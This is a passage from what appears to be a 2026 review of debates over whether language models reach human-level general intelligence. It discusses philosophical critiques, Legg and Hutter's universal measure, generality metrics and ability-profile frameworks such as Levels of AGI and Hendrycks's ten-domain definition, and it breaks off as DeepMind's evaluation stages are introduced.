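In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) made a related objection. He wrote that we do not fully understand how human minds produce behaviour, but we know how language models work because people designed them to predict the next token. He argued that this mechanism explains what the models do, so the explanation does not need to include intelligence. He would accept that a system had artificial general intelligence only if it did something that its known mechanism could not fully explain.

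This sets a standard that no machine could meet without breaking the rules it was built to follow. If neuroscientists one day explained every human action by the firing of neurons, we would say that they had found out how intelligence works, not that nobody had ever been intelligent. "It predicts the next token" is also a very incomplete explanation. It describes what a model does at each step, but not why it predicted "Austin" rather than "Sacramento". Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, adds that our ignorance about human thought doesn't make the systems we built mysterious. That is true, but a process can be both well understood and intelligent.

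Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in a second letter, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). In a longer version, Marcus and his co-authors point out that different abilities can produce similar behaviour. Pigeons, for example, have learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, but this does not show that they can reason about people. In another experiment, language models often agreed with human judges about which news sources were reliable. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the people became less confident or withheld judgement, while the models remained confident.

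Such overconfidence is a real fault, and an examination that counted only correct answers would have missed it. But the researchers found it by collecting more behaviour, including reasons and levels of confidence, so the example supports broadening behavioural tests more than abandoning them.

### Feser's critique

Edward Feser, a philosopher who works in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, rejects the inference from behaviour to intelligence altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence and Magical Thinking* (2019), he compared programming a computer to preparing a conjuring trick. A better trick is more convincing but no closer to real magic, and he thinks a better program likewise only gives a more convincing appearance of intelligence.

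The comparison assumes that a computer only appears to think, and a critic could reply that a machine that solves a new problem has really solved it. Feser defends the assumption with a separate argument, developed from the work of the philosopher James Ross. Suppose a calculator has never dealt with a number above a million. Everything it has done fits the rule for addition, but it also fits a rule that agrees with addition up to a million and gives 5 for anything larger. Examining its circuits does not settle which rule it follows, because the circuits might be faulty, and what counts as a fault depends on what its designers wanted. Feser concludes that no purely physical process is definitely addition. He argues that because a person who adds is definitely adding, human thought must be partly immaterial.

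It follows that even Hauser's pocket calculator does not really calculate. Critics can accept the point about circuits and apply it to people, whose brains also have a limited history and sometimes make mistakes. Perhaps nobody follows a rule with the perfect definiteness Feser requires. He replies that we would then never really reason validly, which would undermine every argument, including the critics' own. The critics need not go that far, since a person may follow a rule definitely enough to reason well even if some imaginable alternatives remain open. On Feser's view, a machine might do everything in the expert tier and still have no thoughts.

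### Goals, bodies and learning from few examples

Other critics say the models lack something that general intelligence requires. Will Conner, in a comment on Daily Nous, suggests that a generally intelligent system must form new goals in new situations and pursue them flexibly. Chen and colleagues agree that language models don't form independent goals, and that even coding agents usually act only when someone gives them a task. But they compare the models to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that answers correctly whenever people consult it and otherwise does nothing, which they think would be intelligent without being autonomous.

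Conner finds this too hasty, and the example does assume part of what it is supposed to show. Answering hard questions usually involves setting smaller goals, such as proving a lemma before a theorem, even though we can imagine an oracle that answers every question without having goals. A model that can set such goals has some of the flexibility Conner wants, but it can't decide which questions are worth pursuing. This gap in breadth of process is serious if the standard is a scientist who chooses her own research, and less important if it is an employee who is good at whatever the manager assigns.

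Marcus and his co-authors add that models have trouble with long tasks and depend on people to set up and correct their work. They were describing models of early 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra. New models may overcome such weaknesses, but that would not settle whether intelligence requires independent goals.

On embodiment, Chen and colleagues reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. They also mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Conner answers that Hawking had a body and acted through it with the help of technology. Hawking was 21 when doctors diagnosed his illness, so he had already learned about the world by moving around in it. Although his case shows that an intelligent person can manage with very little movement, it leaves open whether intelligence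 could develop without any.

There is some evidence that models miss things people learn through their bodies. Segersven and Henttonen describe a Turing test among rock climbers in which a model knew the facts and the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* gives an example that has less to do with the body. Law professors who have studied the question say that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The contributor attributes this to models learning from written decisions, which do not include everything that influences judges.

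These are gaps in breadth of content. They may be large, but most people also know nothing first-hand about climbing or the work of an appeal court. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, object more generally that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, so comparing a machine with an individual leaves out much of it. If they are right, the standard should be what people achieve together, which is much higher than anything Chen and colleagues had in mind.

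The philosopher Elisa Freschi points out that a child learns to speak from far fewer examples than a language model needs. She thinks the simplest explanation is that the child recognises a pattern while the model relies on sheer quantity. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain standard plays just as well as one who took a year. That is a good answer about chess, but learning is itself part of breadth of process, and the faster learner will do better at a game new to both.

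After its initial training, a model can also learn a new pattern from a few examples in a conversation, as other contributors to Leiter Reports point out, though it may need to train on an enormous amount of text first. Freschi's comparison with children shows that children and models need very different amounts of data to learn. It doesn't show how well a trained model can learn something new, which is easier to test directly.

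### Humans as the standard

Chen and colleagues used a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They dismissed the requirement that an intelligent system have a body as an anthropocentric bias, an unjustified preference for the human way of doing things. The philosopher Daniel Story finds this puzzling, because the definition is itself anthropocentric. If some human cognitive tasks involve controlling a body, a disembodied alien might be very intelligent and still not meet the definition.

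The combination is defensible up to a point. Human performance can set the standard even if machines reach it by other means, just as engineers measure engines in horsepower although engines don't work like horses. But if the standard includes steering a car through traffic or calming a frightened child, a system that cannot do these things has not met it, and calling the requirement biased does not change that. Chen and colleagues could reply that such tasks are not purely cognitive, or that they fall outside "almost all". Either reply might be reasonable, but they would need to choose the tasks before looking at what the models can do.

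The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes them for moving from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same. Its author thinks the question itself is a deeper problem, because human-level intelligence involves many different abilities and the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. Marcus and his co-authors also accuse them of weakening the term "AGI", saying it originally meant competence that holds up across a wide range of environments and unfamiliar tasks.

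Some of the disagreement is about resources. A contributor to Leiter Reports thinks it is unfair to excuse a model for being worse at physics than a physicist just because no human has mastered every subject. The model has had far more data, memory and energy than any human, so perhaps we should expect more of it. He compares the models to a projectile fired from a huge cannon, which covers the same distance as a bird but hardly counts as having learned to fly. This is a fair complaint about efficiency, but it matters little to someone who only wants to know what the system can do.

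Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher who works on probability and decision theory, doubts that "general" describes a single scale. On Daily Nous, he suggests that much of the discussion confuses human intelligence with Turing's idea of a universal computer. He accepts that humans are more general than thermostats, calculators and probably most bacteria. But he thinks the abilities of some animals and some artificial systems differ too much from ours for either side to count as more general.

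## Legg and Hutter's universal measure: can all minds be placed on one scale?

Easwaran doubted that generality forms a single scale, but the computer scientists Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter had already proposed a formula for one. They wanted to give any agent, whether a person, a fly or a chess program, one number for its intelligence. If they succeeded, the human level would be a point on a line, and a machine would be either above or below it.

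In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected informal definitions of intelligence and reduced them to a single one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They did not want a score like IQ, which compares a person with a larger group, because machines have no stable population for such a comparison.

### The formula

The environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. Rewards take the place of instructions, as they do in animal training, because the agent may not understand language. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. It should always guess one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, a good agent would notice the pattern and change its guess.

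The agent's universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

In words, take every environment that a computer could simulate, work out how much reward the agent can expect there, multiply it by a weight that is larger for simpler environments, and add up the results. The symbols have these meanings:

- **π** is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far. The rule may involve chance.
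- **μ** is an environment, and **E** is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. A trillion zeros have a low K because a short program can print them all. A long random string usually has a high K, because no program much shorter than the string will print it.
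- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight. Each extra bit in the shortest program halves it.

Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. If simple environments count for more, an agent that prefers simple hypotheses will do better on average.

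*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force, because preferring simple hypotheses works only if the environments an agent meets tend to be simple, which the formula assumes.

The formula ranks very simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that records which action brought the most reward after each observation does better, but it can't cope with an environment that rewards only alternating between two actions, because that requires remembering its last action. Even an agent with this memory may fail in an environment like a playground slide, where resting at the bottom brings a small reward, climbing brings none, and sliding down brings 16 times as much as resting, unless it also plans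 one step ahead. In these examples, each added ability raises the agent's score.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward, but no computer could run it. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would rank, but they suspected that humans might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the senses.

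### Why the score does not measure breadth

To see how the weights affect the measure, suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, with K values of 1, 2 and 3 and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist scores 0.9 in A and 0 in B and C. A generalist scores 0.5 in all three.

| K of A, B and C | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45 | 0.5 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 0.4375 |
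| 3, 2, 1 | 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.1125 | 0.5 × (1/8 + 1/4 + 1/2) = 0.4375 |

With the first set of K values, the specialist ranks higher although it is useless in two of the three environments, so the score doesn't measure breadth. The same is true of the full formula. It covers infinitely many environments, but their weights add up to no more than 1, so a finite number of them determine almost the entire score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a K of 100 or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although almost all environments have a K above 100.

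Legg and Hutter could reply that a very high score does require breadth. In the toy case, the maximum score is 0.875, and with the first set of K values, even a perfect specialist in A could score no more than 0.5. But this is breadth across simple environments, which the formula doesn't group by subject. A hundred variations on the coin game count as a hundred environments, so an agent could do well in many environments and still cover few subjects.

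A high score also doesn't guarantee that an agent works by a general method. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) used a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less. They showed that an agent can score almost as well as AIXI by storing AIXI's early actions in a lookup table, because rewards after the table runs out hardly affect the score. Such an agent is like Block's machine, but with actions instead of conversation. Legg and Hutter accept this kind of result because they do not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside. Their measure therefore concerns how well machines perform and leaves open whether they think.

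### Why the ranking depends on a choice of language

In the second row of the table, both agents behave as before. Only the lengths of the shortest programs have changed, as they can when the programming language changes. Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of language could change the ranking. They pointed out that a translator of fixed length can convert any program from one language to another, so K can increase by no more than the translator's length. But even if the translator is only 20 bits long, an environment's weight could fall by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million.

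Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of language can drastically change an agent's score. They described an environment that gives no reward to any agent whose first action is the same as AIXI's, and full reward to every other agent. In a language where this environment has an extremely short description, it receives almost all the weight, so AIXI scores close to zero. They also proved that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, there is a language in which it scores nearly as high as possible. They concluded that the measure, which Hutter co-invented, is "entirely subjective".

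They added that the languages in their proofs are unnatural. Nobody would choose a language rigged in favour of doing nothing, and large differences, such as the one between an agent that learns and one that acts at random, will probably show up under any ordinary language. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural" for this purpose. We could require short translations to and from some standard language, but we would still have to choose the standard. Legg and Hutter expected the choice of language to matter little for highly intelligent machines, provided that the languages were simple. But if people and advanced machines had similar scores, the choice could still determine which ranked higher.

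Even with an agreed language, nobody could calculate the exact score, because no program can work out K for every environment. Showing that a program is the shortest requires ruling out all the shorter ones, but some of these may run forever, and no general method can identify every program that does. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the score as only asymptotically computable, meaning that a calculation can keep getting closer to it without ever finishing. Legg and Hutter had suggested estimating the score by testing agents in a random sample of environments. This test would be practical, but its results would still depend on the language used to produce the sample.

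### Measuring generality separately

A group led by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo measured an agent's depth (capability) and breadth (generality) separately instead of combining them in one number (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021, *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*). They call an agent fully general if it can solve every task up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is low. A simple assistant that can do a wide range of easy things would have high generality and low capability.

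To calculate the two measures, plot the share of tasks that the agent solves, ψ(h), against their difficulty, h. Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve. Generality, Γ, depends on how close the curve comes to a single step, with complete success up to some difficulty and complete failure beyond it:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

Γ = 1/S

S is the spread. It is zero for a perfect step and grows when an agent fails at easy tasks while succeeding at harder ones. Here are three imaginary agents with the same capability, on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10:

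| What the agent solves | Capability (Ψ) | 2M | Spread (S) | Generality (Γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing harder | 5 | 25 | 0 | No upper limit |
| Everything up to 4, half from 4 to 6, nothing harder | 5 | 26 | 1 | 1 |
| Half of the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 50 | 5 | 0.2 |

The last agent could be a specialist that has mastered half of the test's subjects and knows nothing about the others. Its failures on easy tasks lower its generality, however well it does on hard ones, so the measure separates breadth from depth.

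Judging an agent's generality only by its average score on each task can be misleading. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe two agents that both average 62.5% across six tasks. The first seems more general because it scores something on every task, while the second gets zero on two. But the first misses every question in one subject, whereas the second does well on easy questions and fails mainly on hard ones.

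They also applied the measure to results from 48 people and 12 computer programs that had to complete series of letters, such as a, c, e, g. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but less generality than most people, because they could solve some difficult series that followed this pattern but not some easy ones that followed another. In a different test, however, simple learning programs had about the same capability as the human group and greater generality.

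The results depend on how researchers rate difficulty. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers, changing the difficulty rating changed which program ranked as most general. The measure also applies only to the tasks in the test. A program could have unlimited generality on letter series and be unable to do anything else. Researchers comparing a person with a machine still have to choose the range of tasks, a choice Legg and Hutter had tried to avoid by including every computable environment.

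### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that intelligence can be placed on a single scale only by making arbitrary choices. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, but conclude that it has a huge number of dimensions, because there are so many possible goals and environments and so many equally reasonable ways to sort and weight them. If one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, they write, another model that is about as plausible will give a very different result.

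Suppose a machine scores 9 out of 10 for mathematics and 2 for handling objects, and a person scores 5 and 6. If the two abilities count equally, the machine and the person both average 5.5. If mathematics counts for 70% of the total, the machine leads by 6.9 to 5.3. If handling objects counts for 70%, the person leads by 5.7 to 4.1. More accurate testing wouldn't settle which should rank higher, because the test scores are the same in each case and only the weights change.

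Chilson and Schwitzgebel criticise the common picture in which AI progresses from narrow systems to human-level AGI and then to superintelligence. They think the human level is a poor landmark because people keep moving it, as they did after machines mastered chess. It is also hard to justify making humans the standard when other animals, such as apes, presumably have general intelligence too. Humans also succeed only in a limited range of environments. We cannot detect electric fields in water or dodge softballs while hovering, but it would be unfair to call us stupid for that.

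They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of savant systems, which greatly exceed people at some things and fall well below them at others. Schneider puts chatbots such as ChatGPT in this category. She uses "strict AGI" for a system that behaves just like a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks, and argues that it need not come before superintelligence. A savant system would have to lose some of its abilities to become strict AGI. People waiting for a humanlike machine as a warning of superintelligence may therefore never get that warning.

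Someone who believes in a single scale could accept this. A machine on its way to superintelligence could match a person's total with a different mix of abilities, as two hikers can pass the three-quarter mark of a climb on different paths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that intelligence has no definite summit or three-quarter mark.

They suggest describing minds by how familiar they are. An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do, and inwardly familiar if it also works as we do. A Turing test measures outward familiarity in conversation. AI is strange intelligence, so people should expect it to make mistakes that few humans would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. One such mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions show that people lack it. A high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has general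 intelligence either, because the ability to solve the test's puzzles may go along with other abilities in people but need not in a machine.

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by formal means, holding that a claim about AGI is undefined until someone specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, what counts as success, and how much time, memory and other resources the system may use. Calling a system "human-level" does not specify these, because people differ greatly and are good mainly at the tasks their surroundings have prepared them for.

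These arguments don't rule out every comparison. Suppose a person scores 5 out of 10 on each of a hundred kinds of task, while a calculator scores 10 on arithmetic and 0 on the rest. The calculator comes out ahead only if arithmetic counts for more than half of the total, which would be hard to defend. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible standard. One system can therefore be far below the human level, and another far above it, under every reasonable weighting, while the ranking of many systems in between depends on the weighting chosen. The human level is thus a wide region with unclear boundaries, and a savant system may stay in it for a long time.

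### Whether abilities rise and fall together

One scale could still be a useful approximation if systems that are better at one thing are usually better at others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the rest, and he proposed a common factor, *g*, to explain it. If AI systems showed similar correlations, different weightings of the tasks would rank them similarly.

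*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme possibilities. Each benchmark, or standard test, might measure a separate ability that has nothing to do with the others. Or one general ability might account for everything that the benchmarks have in common. Studies of language models have found something much closer to a general ability:

- *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which the average correlations between benchmarks were 0.56 and 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match. It also describes a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, who found that a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores.
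- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor that accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks.
- *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that all the correlations between six major benchmarks were positive. But scores on a programming test, HumanEval, had almost no connection with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.04, although some of the correlations in this comparison may come from as few as five models.

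These results support a rough ranking of language models, but the case for ranking people and machines together is much weaker. The benchmarks cover only some abilities, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* warns that many of them measure the same thing. If a test battery is mostly written questions about science, mathematics and code, a strong common factor doesn't show that a high-scoring model can also interpret a cluttered room or pick up an egg.

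Most of the models also learn from similar text by similar methods, and a company that spends more on training may improve many abilities at once. A correlation between abilities among such models needn't hold for other kinds of systems. Calculators, for example, are good at arithmetic but lack the other abilities that tend to accompany it in people.

A common factor also describes a group, not an individual. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed the results of 496 people on a maze test and found no factor that explained more than about 12% of the variance, yet some individuals were very general by their measure. Conversely, a group of models could have a strong common factor even if they all had the same large gap in their abilities. Finding such gaps requires tests of many different abilities, which is one reason some researchers score machines against a full profile of human abilities.

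### Whether human intelligence is general

Comparisons between machines and people usually assume that human intelligence is general. In December 2025, two leading AI researchers disagreed about this in public. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, told a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He said that human intelligence is highly specialised and that our belief that it is general is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they cannot search enough moves or remember enough positions.

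Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but he called brains "extremely general" because, like a Turing machine, given enough time, memory and data, they could in theory learn anything computable. He also found it remarkable that people had invented chess, science and aircraft with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

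LeCun and three colleagues developed his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They reply that even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, they have limited time, memory and attention, so they can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say we feel general because we cannot perceive our own blind spots. They add that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

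Neither side's main example settles the question. Carlsen's losses to computers show that human depth at one game is limited, but chess is still one of the many things people can learn. Echolocation, which Goldfeder and colleagues also mention, is better evidence that human breadth is limited. The universality in Hassabis's comparison with Turing machines doesn't distinguish a person from an ordinary laptop, which can run any program that fits in its memory. His claim about learning is stronger, but it concerns an imaginary brain with as much time and memory as it needs.

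If "general" means able to handle every possible problem, no finite system is general, and the word is useless for comparing them. People clearly qualify, far more than bees or chess programs, if it means able to learn many of the different things that matter in human life. LeCun and Hassabis disagree partly because they have different ranges of tasks in mind, as we would expect from Majumdar's argument.

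Goldfeder and colleagues also reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unfeasible, because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single method works best for every problem. But Legg and Hutter give simpler problems more weight, and an agent can gain an advantage by favoring them. A scale can also be useful even if nothing reaches the top. The objection works better against treating a perfect score as a practical goal for AI research.

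Their own proposed goal is "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could learn useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills rather than how many it already has. This avoids an endless checklist of tasks, since a system would not have to be good at everything from the start.

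The paper recommends specialisation and questions whether one AI should fold both proteins and laundry. Yet a system that could learn to beat people at any human task would need enormous breadth. The paper suggests building it from specialised parts, much as the brain has different systems for different jobs. Whether those parts made up one mind would depend on how they were connected, as with the programs on Rapaport's laptop.

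The proposal also has the problem of weights. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they have not defined which tasks are useful, and leave that debate to others. Even with an agreed list, a system would learn different tasks at different speeds. One machine might learn a new language in a day and carpentry in a year, while another did the reverse. To rank them, someone would have to decide how much weight to give languages and carpentry.

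## Scoring a machine against a profile of human abilities

Goldfeder and colleagues left others to decide which tasks matter. One way to decide is to start from what people can do, a far shorter list than every environment a computer could simulate. Researchers can then test a machine on each kind of ability and compare its results with people's. This gives a profile with a separate human level for each ability. Three detailed proposals take this approach, and Shane Legg, who had earlier looked for a universal measure, is an author of two of them.

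### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed nine definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and related ideas. They noted that many definitions don't specify which tasks or which people they refer to. Their scheme, which Google DeepMind first presented in 2023 as "Levels of AGI", grades systems by depth and breadth. They agreed with Turing that what a machine can do is a separate question from whether it thinks, and they graded only what it can do.

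| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None yet |
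| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet |

The placements are approximate and date from 2023. The only change to the levels since then is that Level 4, originally called "Virtuoso", was renamed.

A calculator meets the Level 5 standard in arithmetic because it outperforms every human, but Morris and colleagues did not count it as AI. That judgement must depend on how a calculator works or on what people usually call AI, although one of their own principles is to grade capabilities, not processes.

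To earn a level in the general column, a system has to meet that level's standard on most cognitive tasks, including some that involve learning new skills. The best language models of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging at most other tasks, such as mathematics. Morris and colleagues therefore rated them Emerging AGI overall. They rated autonomy on a separate scale, so a system could be highly capable and still act only when someone asked it to.

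The rating depends heavily on the word "most". Suppose a test has 100 tasks and a system matches the median skilled adult on 70 of them. The system is Competent AGI if a simple majority is enough, but only Emerging AGI if the threshold is 90. Morris and colleagues expected the required share to be very high but probably not 100%, since people are generally intelligent even though they fail at some things. They did not settle on a figure or choose the tasks. They wanted a test that people could keep adding to, because no list could include everything a general intelligence can do.

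Without an agreed test, a system's level is partly a matter of opinion. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the consultancy Forrester has classed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as an early form of competent AGI because of how it learns, collaborates and builds tools. These criteria are quite different from a percentile on most cognitive tasks.

### A fixed list of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaced the open-ended set of tasks with a fixed list of abilities. It defines AGI as AI with mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Most of the list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is based on factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of mental tests on which the same people tend to do well.

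The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the psychologist Kevin McGrew's version has 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones. Hendrycks and colleagues, who include McGrew, left out six of the broad abilities, among them smell, touch and bodily movement. They derived ten domains from the rest and gave each a maximum of 10 points.

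| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
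| Long-term memory storage | Recall yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly choose the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Within each domain, the points are divided among narrower abilities. In reasoning, GPT-5 got 2 out of 2 for deduction, 2 out of 4 for induction, 2 out of 2 for understanding other people's mental states, 1 out of 1 for planning, and 0 out of 1 for working out the hidden sorting rule, for a total of 7 out of 10. A system that is better at mathematics than any well-educated adult still gets only 10 points for mathematics, so its extra ability there cannot make up for points lost in other domains.

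Hendrycks and colleagues described the tasks but did not produce an automatic test. They expected people to grade systems by hand with the best tests available, so two graders could give the same model different totals. In August 2026 the project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, still presented the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 came out in 2025, so its total is a poor guide to what systems can do in late 2026.

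GPT-5 scored 0 for storing long-term memories. It could use what someone had told it earlier in a conversation, but it kept almost nothing for the next one. ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다* reports that the researchers think only this gap needs a research breakthrough. They expect ordinary research and engineering to close the others.

### What an average hides

A total out of 100 is the average of ten domain scores, each out of 100, and very different systems can have the same average. If one system scores 60 in all ten domains and another scores 100 in six and 0 in four, both have an arithmetic mean of 60. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 60 for the first system and 0 for the second, because a single zero score makes the product zero.

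Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, criticised the arithmetic mean on this ground. He argued that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, and that an average lets strengths hide failures. Both means belong to a family of averages with the formula:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p controls how much a high score can make up for a low one. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean. Negative values of p penalize low scores more heavily, and as p approaches negative infinity the result approaches the lowest score.

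| Ten scores | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p approaching 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Six of 100, four of 0 | 60 | 36 | 0 |

Fourati averaged the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gave GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24. He pointed out that 24 was closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2 than the model's arithmetic mean was. ARC-AGI-2 is a reasoning test on which versions of GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18%. This is weak support for his method, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are different quantities, and their closeness may be a coincidence.

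Strict averages are also very sensitive to small differences near zero. Fourati replaced each zero with a tiny positive number because GPT-5's geometric mean would otherwise be 0, and this gave it a geometric mean of 16. If GPT-5 had scored 1 out of 100 for storing memories instead of 0, its geometric mean would have been about 39. A score of 30 would have raised the geometric mean to about 54 but the arithmetic mean by only 3 points. A measure that changes this much when a model remembers one or two things is hard to use for tracking progress.

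The result also depends on how finely researchers divide the abilities. GPT-5 scored 70% for reasoning, but Fourati found that the geometric mean of its scores on the five parts of reasoning was only 5%, or 19% if the parts kept their different weights. He took this as a sign that the published domain scores were too generous. But if researchers kept dividing, they would eventually find a zero in almost any system, and in most people. Someone who cannot hold a tune would score zero in a domain called "musical rhythm and pitch", which would make their overall geometric mean zero.

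People can also have a severe gap in one ability and still be generally intelligent. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of facts or events. He scored above average on an intelligence test two years later, but he needed care for the rest of his life. His case counts against Fourati's claim that a system with no long-term memory cannot be general, but it supports Fourati's view that such a gap is far more serious than the loss of a tenth of the total score.

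Hendrycks and colleagues recognized this problem. They wrote that a system with a total of 90% and a zero for long-term storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommended publishing the whole profile along with the total. The choice of average doesn't affect which systems reach 100%, because no score can exceed 100 and each of these averages reaches 100 only if all ten scores do. It does matter with a slightly lower threshold. Adam Khoja, a co-author, used a total of at least 95% in a forecast that ZDNet Korea quotes. A system could reach that total with full marks in nine domains and only half marks in reasoning.

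### DeepMind's cognitive framework

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) give no total score in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Drawing on neuroscience, cognitive science and mental testing, they list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. They add two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. They treat speed separately because it depends partly on factors such as hardware and network connections.

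The evaluation has three stages:

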